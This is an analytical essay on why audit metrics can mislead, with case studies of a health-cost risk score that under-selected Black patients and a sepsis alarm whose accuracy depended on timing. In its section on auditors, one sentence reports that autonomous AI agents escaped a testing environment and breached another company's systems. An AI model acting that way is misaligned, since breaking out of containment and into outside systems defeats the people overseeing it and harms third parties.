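# Limits of quantitative metrics in auditing algorithmic systems

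## What an audit metric measures and how it can mislead

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an algorithmic system against a stated standard. The system may rank job applicants, pick welfare claims for investigation, choose who sees an advertisement or answer questions in a chat window. The standard may come from a statute, a contract or the company's own promises. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and how someone has said it should behave. Auditors can use interviews and documents, but many mainly report numbers, such as an accuracy score, a rate of harmful answers or the ratio of two groups' chances of selection. Such a number is an audit metric when somebody offers it as evidence that the system meets the standard.

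In many audits of algorithms, the auditor feeds in matched cases and compares the outputs. Auditors used the same method to test for housing discrimination during the American civil rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s, when new laws banned racial discrimination in housing and employment, and campaigners and researchers wanted to know whether landlords obeyed them. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) recounts how auditors sent actors of different races to ask about the same kinds of housing, with the same script and similar incomes. On average, landlords turned Black applicants away more often and quoted them higher rents.

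### Who carries out the audit

Auditors differ in how much they can see and how freely they can report it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey that catalogued 189 organisations, sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff conduct the review. They can usually inspect the code and training data and are well placed to get faults fixed, but companies seldom publish what they find. Amazon was an exception in 2018, when the press reported that it had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

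A second-party auditor works under contract with the company, and the contract can limit what the auditor examines. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an outside consultancy that found no bias. According to Geiger and colleagues, HireVue had excluded its most disputed features, including facial analysis, from the audit. A third-party auditor, such as a journalist, an academic or a campaign group, has no contract with the company. In one of the best-known third-party audits, the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

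These labels are not settled. Raji and colleagues reserve "third party" for a nominally independent body engaged to do the audit, and they note that the work of journalists and academics is not conventionally counted as auditing. More than half of the documents reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which covers audits of whole AI systems, do not specify an auditor's role. It is more useful to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication than to know the label.

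Independent auditors typically have only "black-box" access, meaning that they can send inputs and read outputs, while staff have "white-box" access to the model's internals. The value of inside access depends on the auditor's task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups, then trained simulated auditors to estimate those gaps with varying numbers of queries, computing power and views into the model. Queries and computing power improved the estimates more than inside access did. But inside access was decisive in a companion experiment, where the auditor had to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to some other input. An outsider can therefore often measure a gap quite well if the answers are genuine, but it is hard to check from outside whether they are.

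Companies still control much of what outside investigators can examine and publish. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

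### From a principle to a number

A metric results from a chain of choices, however independent the auditor is. Waiting times in English emergency departments are an example. The principle is that people who fall ill suddenly should get care in time. The construct, the thing one would like to measure but cannot observe directly, is the timeliness of care. It has no natural unit, because an hour's wait matters more for a stroke than for a sprained wrist. The proxy, the observable quantity used in its place, is the recorded time between a patient's arrival and when somebody sees them. The number is the share of patients seen within four hours, so a wait of three hours and fifty minutes counts the same as a wait of ten minutes.

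In the 2000s, the English health service set targets for waiting times. Hospitals reported seeing 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time, according to a case study by Bevan and Hood that Thomas and Uminsky (2020) discuss in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. This gap of 21 percentage points is between two measurements of the same proxy, so it is separate from the question of whether four-hour waits were the right thing to measure.

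Social scientists use measurement modelling to write down the assumptions that link a construct to observable data and test them before anyone uses the results. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this method to the study of algorithms. Even measuring height requires assumptions, such as whether shoes count and how to measure somebody who uses a wheelchair. If each measurement equals the true value plus an error, averaging many measurements recovers the true value only when the errors average zero. The errors in heights on dating websites do not average zero, because men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove an error that consistently runs in one direction for a group.

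Such an assumption can cost people money. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish between a measurement's reliability, which is whether it gives the same answer when what it measures has not changed, and its construct validity, which is whether it captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Their running example is the scoring of teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, a practice in many US school districts. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Unless his teaching had changed dramatically, the measure was unreliable. A measure can also be reliable but invalid, like a clock that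 is always an hour slow.

There are seven kinds of evidence for validity, including face, content, convergent and discriminant validity. Face validity means that the results look plausible, which a teacher's score that leaps from 6 to 96 does not. Content validity means that the measure covers all of the construct and nothing else. Test results fall short because they cover only part of what a good teacher does. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other, already tested measures of the same thing. One teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Discriminant validity means that the measure does not pick up some other construct. A teaching score lacks it if the score actually measures the wealth of the neighbourhood.

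Predictive validity means that the measure predicts related facts that were not among its inputs, as height predicts weight. Hypothesis validity means that the measure agrees with what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct, for example that people of higher social and economic standing tend to be healthier. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the numbers. When districts used teacher scores in deciding which teachers to keep, teachers had reason to teach to the test. A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is always a matter of degree.

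A standard fairness check can miss a lack of discriminant validity, because an algorithm can satisfy a fairness criterion across groups and still predict the wrong quantity, as Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccuracy in the claim as a proxy, which included honest mistakes. Coston proposes a statistical test that compares how well the algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes with how well it predicts something it should not be predicting, such as race. The algorithm passes only if its error is reliably larger for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one. In a demonstration on university admissions, the test established validity with respect to gender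 but could not establish it for race. A failure to pass is inconclusive, but it does prompt developers to reconsider what they are predicting.

### Five metrics from one table

Most group fairness metrics come from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts every case by what the system predicted and what was true. For example, a hypothetical tool reads 1,000 applications for a home-repair grant from each of two groups. If it predicts that an application contains a serious error, it flags the application for an official to investigate. It sends the rest straight to payment. A "positive" here is a flag, which is bad for the applicant.

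| | How to get it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | serious error, flagged | 60 | 120 |
| False positives | no serious error, flagged | 40 | 80 |
| False negatives | serious error, not flagged | 40 | 80 |
| True negatives | no serious error, not flagged | 860 | 720 |
| Selection rate | advanced ÷ everyone in the group | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1.00 | 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 |
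| False positive rate | false positives ÷ everyone without a serious error | 40 ÷ 900 = 4.4% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone in the group | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ everyone flagged | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |

The metrics in the last three rows have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged, and are easy to confuse. Their denominators differ: everyone who should not have been flagged, everyone in the group, or everyone flagged.

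An auditor could make this tool look fair or unfair without making an arithmetic error. The impact ratio of 0.89 passes the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as grounds for scrutiny. The false discovery rates are identical, so a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Yet an applicant in group B whose form is in order is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. The impact ratio also drops to 0.5 if the auditor computes it from flag rates (10% and 20%) instead of approval rates.

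Calculation alone cannot settle which fairness metric matters, because fairness is what Jacobs and Wallach call an essentially contested construct: people understand it in several ways, some of them incompatible, and which one seems right depends on the context. The dispute over COMPAS is an example. ProPublica showed that the tool wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, so its false positive rates were unequal. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at the same rate, so its false discovery rates were equal. Both metrics were sound, but the first reflects the principle that the burden of mistakes should fall evenly, and the second that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. When the groups' underlying reoffending rates differ, a system like COMPAS cannot satisfy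 both.

Jacobs and Wallach conclude that such disputes are about values, and that conducting them in mathematical terms excludes the people with the most at stake. That seems right about the choice between the two metrics, but COMPAS had another problem that agreeing on a definition of fairness would not have fixed. Its developers counted a person as having reoffended if the police arrested them again within two years. This measure misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people, so the "truth" in the confusion matrix was only a proxy for reoffending.

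### When a measure becomes a target

Metrics also change once people have a stake in them. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries looked for quantities with a stable relation to inflation and adopted them as targets, and in most cases the relation then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975, and Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes a tendency, and a metric can lose its meaning for at least three different reasons.

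A metric can mislead because people deliberately manipulate it. To meet England's waiting-time targets, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances and counted stretchers in hallways as beds. In several US states, teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores. Thomas and Uminsky note that an honest teacher who inherits a class with inflated scores may seem to have lowered its performance, and can lose their job for it.

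Optimising for a metric can undermine the goal behind it even when nobody is dishonest. YouTube once used watch time to measure how happy people were with its videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, says that this rewarded conspiracy theories, since viewers who come to distrust other media keep watching. Machine learning is especially prone to the problem because training a model consists of improving a number. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, illustrates the mildest form with a basketball team that picks its players on height alone. Height and skill are only loosely correlated, so the tallest candidates will rarely be the best. The problem is worse when optimisation pushes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish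 a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur.

Gaming means improving a score without the improvement it was meant to show. It includes both manipulation and optimisation, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. With honest drift, the score was accurate when it was measured, but the system has since changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether and how much to invest in startups with identical pitches, varying only the founder's name and university, and repeated the exercise a year later. Of the four models in the original audit, the providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the access route Facchini used. The fourth, available under the same name, still favoured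 graduates of elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

### What numbers are good for

Auditors have good reasons to keep using metrics. Other people can repeat the calculation, or run the same test on a rival product or next year's version and compare the results. To dispute a result, a company has to find a fault in the method or produce a different figure. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that labelled faces as female or male, and found all of them less accurate on faces that were both darker and more feminine. Geiger and colleagues report that none of the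 companies contested the figures. Two years later, a follow-up audit found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the same systems.

An audit can also mislead by leaving out a metric. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, it found error rates for Asian and African American people up to 100 times those for white men. Gender Shades found a real gap in accuracy, though its critics were right that equal accuracy would not settle whether the police should use the technology. Their point is a reason to ask further questions in addition to measuring accuracy. Despite their worries about metrics, Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several at once, because several are harder to game than one, along with first-hand accounts from the people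 affected.

The nine cases that follow involve three failures. A company can satisfy a metric without improving anybody's outcome. A metric can be correct without capturing the principle it stands for. A metric can also miss deployment harms, which arise from a system's use among real people and institutions and may not appear in earlier tests. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, when the data shift and users begin to adapt to what the system does.

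## A health risk score that measured cost instead of need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose which patients to invite. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

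Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), audited one of the most widely used of these tools. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, developed by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. The researchers had no contact with the company until they had finished, but they saw far more than most outsiders do. They obtained the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict and the patients' later medical records through a large academic hospital that used it.

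### How the score chose patients

The study covered 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. It automatically put forward anyone scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

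Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients whom the programme would help most. Nobody can observe this benefit directly, because that would require seeing how the same patient fares both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developer used future cost to measure need. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) discusses a field study of data scientists in which Passi and Barocas found that such choices take judgement and negotiation.

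Cost was a defensible choice because insurers already record it, sicker people cost more on average, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. That comparison could not have revealed a problem with using cost as the measure. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking a measure against others that have not been properly validated can create a false sense of security.

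### Equal costs, unequal illness

The study's main test was calibration. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. In symbols, E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E means the average. The auditor has to choose Y, and Obermeyer and colleagues ran the test once with cost and once with illness.

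| Outcome among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The score was close to perfectly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had on average one more chronic condition than white patients.

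A count of conditions is also a proxy for health, since a condition is counted only if the patient has seen a doctor who diagnosed it. The researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated from earlier clinical research that the gap in blood sugar alone corresponded to a 30% difference in death rates.

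The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients. Suppose spending rises in proportion to illness, at k_W dollars per condition for white patients and a smaller amount, k_B, for Black patients. If both groups have the same spending at a given score, then k_B × h_B = k_W × h_W, where h is the average number of conditions, so h_B must be larger than h_W. Spending about a fifth less per condition on Black patients is enough to produce the gap between 3.8 and 4.8 conditions, and a more accurate forecast of cost would not have closed it.

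Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, childcare and mistrust of doctors. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

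A check on selection rates would also have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically, so the software selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Dividing the white selection rate by the Black rate gives an impact ratio of about 0.63, which the four-fifths rule would flag as a possible adverse impact on white patients. Jacobs and Wallach treat the Black share of about 18% as a warning sign in itself, given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. But that share looks low only when compared with data on how ill the patients were.

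### What a different target would change

To estimate how many Black patients the score missed, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure describes the size of the bias, and a hospital should not expect to reach it with a better score. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance, and it never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient. For a more realistic comparison, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. One target was avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

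| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but all three were reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients. The Black share of the top group still nearly doubled between the first model and the third, so someone comparing only predictive performance might have underestimated how much the choice of model mattered. The bias arose even though none of the models used race as an input, and correcting it did not require adding race.

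Avoidable cost is arguably the right target if the aim is to save money, because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. It tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to reach the sickest patients has more reason to predict chronic conditions.

### What the company did

Optum repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used stored data, so it does not show that any hospital enrolled different patients. At the time, Optum did not comment on whether it would build the change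 into the product.

In public, the company was more defensive. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had validated its cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading" in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, saying that hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information and especially with doctors' expertise.

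Doctors could in principle have corrected the score when deciding which patients to enroll, but at this hospital they mostly did not. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the study's own test. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

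The *Science* study gave other companies a new test to run. Milliman, which sells its own risk models, used the study's definition of bias to check two of them on Medicare patients and reported no sign of bias (Milliman 2020). The company has an obvious interest in that result, but comparing how ill patients are at equal scores is a more demanding test than checking how accurately a model predicts cost.

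*Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that health researchers still often use spending or the number of medical visits as a proxy for health. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that insurers need cost forecasts to set prices and reserves, but that the same forecasts may be the wrong basis for deciding who should get more care.

There are now also metrics for comparing targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested one, AEquity, on 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, and reports that it could identify the least biased of three candidates: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Such a metric can only compare outcomes that somebody has recorded. For health, this obstacle is more practical than fundamental. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social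 Systems* (2025) contrasts true criminal behaviour, which nobody can fully observe, with health needs, which doctors could assess in detail if someone paid for the assessments.

### How common the problem is

Nobody has a reliable count of systems that predict the wrong thing, but there is some evidence about whether the usual metrics would catch them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed computing research that proposes ways to measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles, and collected 791 measures from 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, and seven eighths of the fairness measures examined a model or its output. Impact Pro's model and output looked sound if one took its prediction target for granted.

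Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced. Their review covers measures that researchers proposed, and practicing auditors may work differently. Still, an auditor who picked a fairness measure from this literature would probably pick one that compares outputs between groups, and would need some other reason to question the prediction target.

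Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a case much like Impact Pro. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a national system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children every month and suggests alerts for the top 5%. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best, even though it was not the closest to the harm in question. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, because places are limited, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them.

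The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But only about 3 in 1,000 children were separated from their families, so most of the ranking consisted of placing children at little risk of separation below those at higher risk. At the alert threshold, the model caught 73% of the separations. It would flag about 50 of every 1,000 children, including two of the three who were later separated. The other 48 might be false alarms or children in danger whom the state never reached, and accuracy figures based on separations can't be used to determine which.

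Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that, across their work in Latin America, Africa and Asia, they repeatedly found targets that had been chosen for their predictability, but the child-welfare system is the only case they document in detail. Their thirteen projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region were short assessments, which they decline to call audits, and the problems they found there mostly concern data quality, privacy and governance. The child-welfare report has never been published, so outsiders cannot check it. The larger difficulty is that so few systems have been examined. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in ten years, while researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

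### Whether an audit should question the objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the health score in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* to argue that many audits start too late. Once an institution has decided what a system should predict, an audit can confirm that the system predicts it accurately and evenly, and so certify an unequal policy. They call this "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes compliance metrics and returns to the public with the authority of an audit, even if nobody intends to deceive. UnitedHealth's 2019 reply was a mild example, since it cited the researchers' own work as proof that the cost model predicted cost.

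Their remedy is a "power test" of four questions, which they would add to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews:

- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and why do the chosen proxies represent the goal?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors, including the time and paperwork of putting them right?
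- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Parts of this already exist. In its voluntary risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to document a system's purpose and decide whether to go ahead at all. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve the affected groups "where appropriate".

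A quantitative audit found the flaw in Impact Pro, which is a problem for this argument. Obermeyer and colleagues used an existing metric, calibration, and found that the score was calibrated when the outcome was cost but not when it was illness. Ragnedda and Ruiu are right about audits that take their outcome from the developer, but an auditor who chooses a different outcome can test the objective itself numerically.

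Their first question probably would not have been enough either. They say it would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice, but the developer had respectable reasons for choosing cost and could have written them down. Showing that the choice mattered, and how much, required medical records linked to the scores. An auditor with only the scores and the costs could have suspected a problem but not tested for it, so the right to see outcomes other than the one the developer chose may be worth more than a written justification of the target.

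After the measurements are made, a hospital still has to choose what its score should predict, and the power test is more useful for that choice. No calculation can settle whether the score should predict avoidable cost or chronic conditions, and the hospital's managers and patients may well disagree. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the people affected to have a say in the objective before a system goes into use, while the objective is still easy to change.

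## A sepsis alarm whose accuracy depended on when it was measured

Epic Systems designed the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, and hospitals used it to find sepsis. It therefore avoided the main fault of the health risk score, which predicted cost when hospitals cared about need. But the model's measured accuracy ranged from very good to no better than chance, depending on which of its predictions the evaluators counted.

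Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to federal figures in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% rise in mortality. Yet doctors can often be certain of sepsis only in hindsight.

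More than half of US hospitals and health systems keep their patients' health records in Epic's software. In 2018 the company released a model that used those records to compute a sepsis score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and each chose the score that would trigger an alert to staff, so they could examine the patient and start treatment sooner.

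### What the AUC measures

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of septic patients who score above each possible alert threshold against the share of other patients who do. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Chance would give 0.5, and the Latin American child-welfare model scored 0.94 on the same measure.

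The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital picks or on how common the condition is, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But those two factors together determine how many alerts ward staff receive and how many are false. The AUC also doesn't measure how much advance warning a score gives.

A model that rescores patients all day produces several hundred scores for someone who stays four days, but the AUC is calculated from one score per patient. Evaluators usually take the highest score before some cut-off, such as the moment when the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Moving the cut-off changes the AUC even if the model and the patients stay the same.

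### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and would have triggered an alert in 6,971 stays (18%).

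Three of these percentages are enough to work out how many alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays (the prevalence), the model flagged 33% of those cases (its sensitivity), and it flagged 18.1% of all stays (the alert rate):

correct alerts ÷ all alerts = (0.066 × 0.33) ÷ 0.181 = 0.12

Of the 6,971 patients flagged, 843 (12%) had sepsis and 6,128 did not. This 12% is the positive predictive value, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Among patients without an alert, 5% had sepsis.

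Even the correct alerts were often unnecessary, because all but 183 of those 843 patients received timely antibiotics anyway. If staff had checked each flagged patient only once, they would have had to check about 38 to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. If they had re-examined patients every time the score was high, they would have needed to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports.

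The AUC does not capture this burden, which is a deployment harm. False alarms take time away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. They can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff get used to dismissing alerts, including correct ones. The 2021 study counted alerts but did not observe how staff responded.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company also argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a real potential benefit, but it has to be weighed against all the other alerts. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because 6 was within Epic's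 recommended range and a higher threshold would have missed still more cases. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and delayed detection. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

A difference in definitions probably explains more of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

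### Counting only the early predictions

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using three different cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
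| Only those before the criteria and before the first related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The related orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. The first row includes scores computed after doctors had diagnosed and treated the patient, so its excellent AUC is weak evidence that the model can predict sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so the alerts in the third row were about as accurate as picking patients at random.

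The second row looks like a fair test, since all its scores came before the patient met the criteria. But a score can also rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose events unfold like this:

1. At 10:00, a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient, suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. The treatment appears in the health record. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its next score rises above the alert threshold.
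3. At 11:00, test results show that an organ is failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria.
4. An evaluator later looks up the highest score before 11:00, finds a high one and counts the case as an early detection.

The doctor has learned nothing from this alert. Patients whom no doctor suspects of sepsis tend not to get these orders, so their scores stay lower. As long as doctors' suspicions are often right, the model will rank patients fairly well if its scores reflect those suspicions. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. At Michigan, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, so there was plenty of opportunity for leakage.

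Leakage was probably not the only reason for the drop, since any model has less information to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell when they excluded scores after the first order, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is a good guide, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from the difficulty of predicting earlier, and leakage may account for much of the rest. An order is also only a proxy for suspicion, since doctors request blood tests for other reasons. Whatever the cause, before doctors acted, a hospital could not use the score to identify which patients would develop sepsis.

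The problem also appeared outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

### The revised model

These figures are for an older version of the product. Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

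The new version of the sepsis model outperformed the original at every site where the two were compared. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 visits and stays across four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Counting only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis lowered the range to between 0.80 and 0.90.

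Most alerts were still false. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients without a blood count who met the criteria in that hour. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases from the evaluation.

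The new definition also has a timing problem, because a patient counts as having Sepsis-3 only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A live alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the launch.

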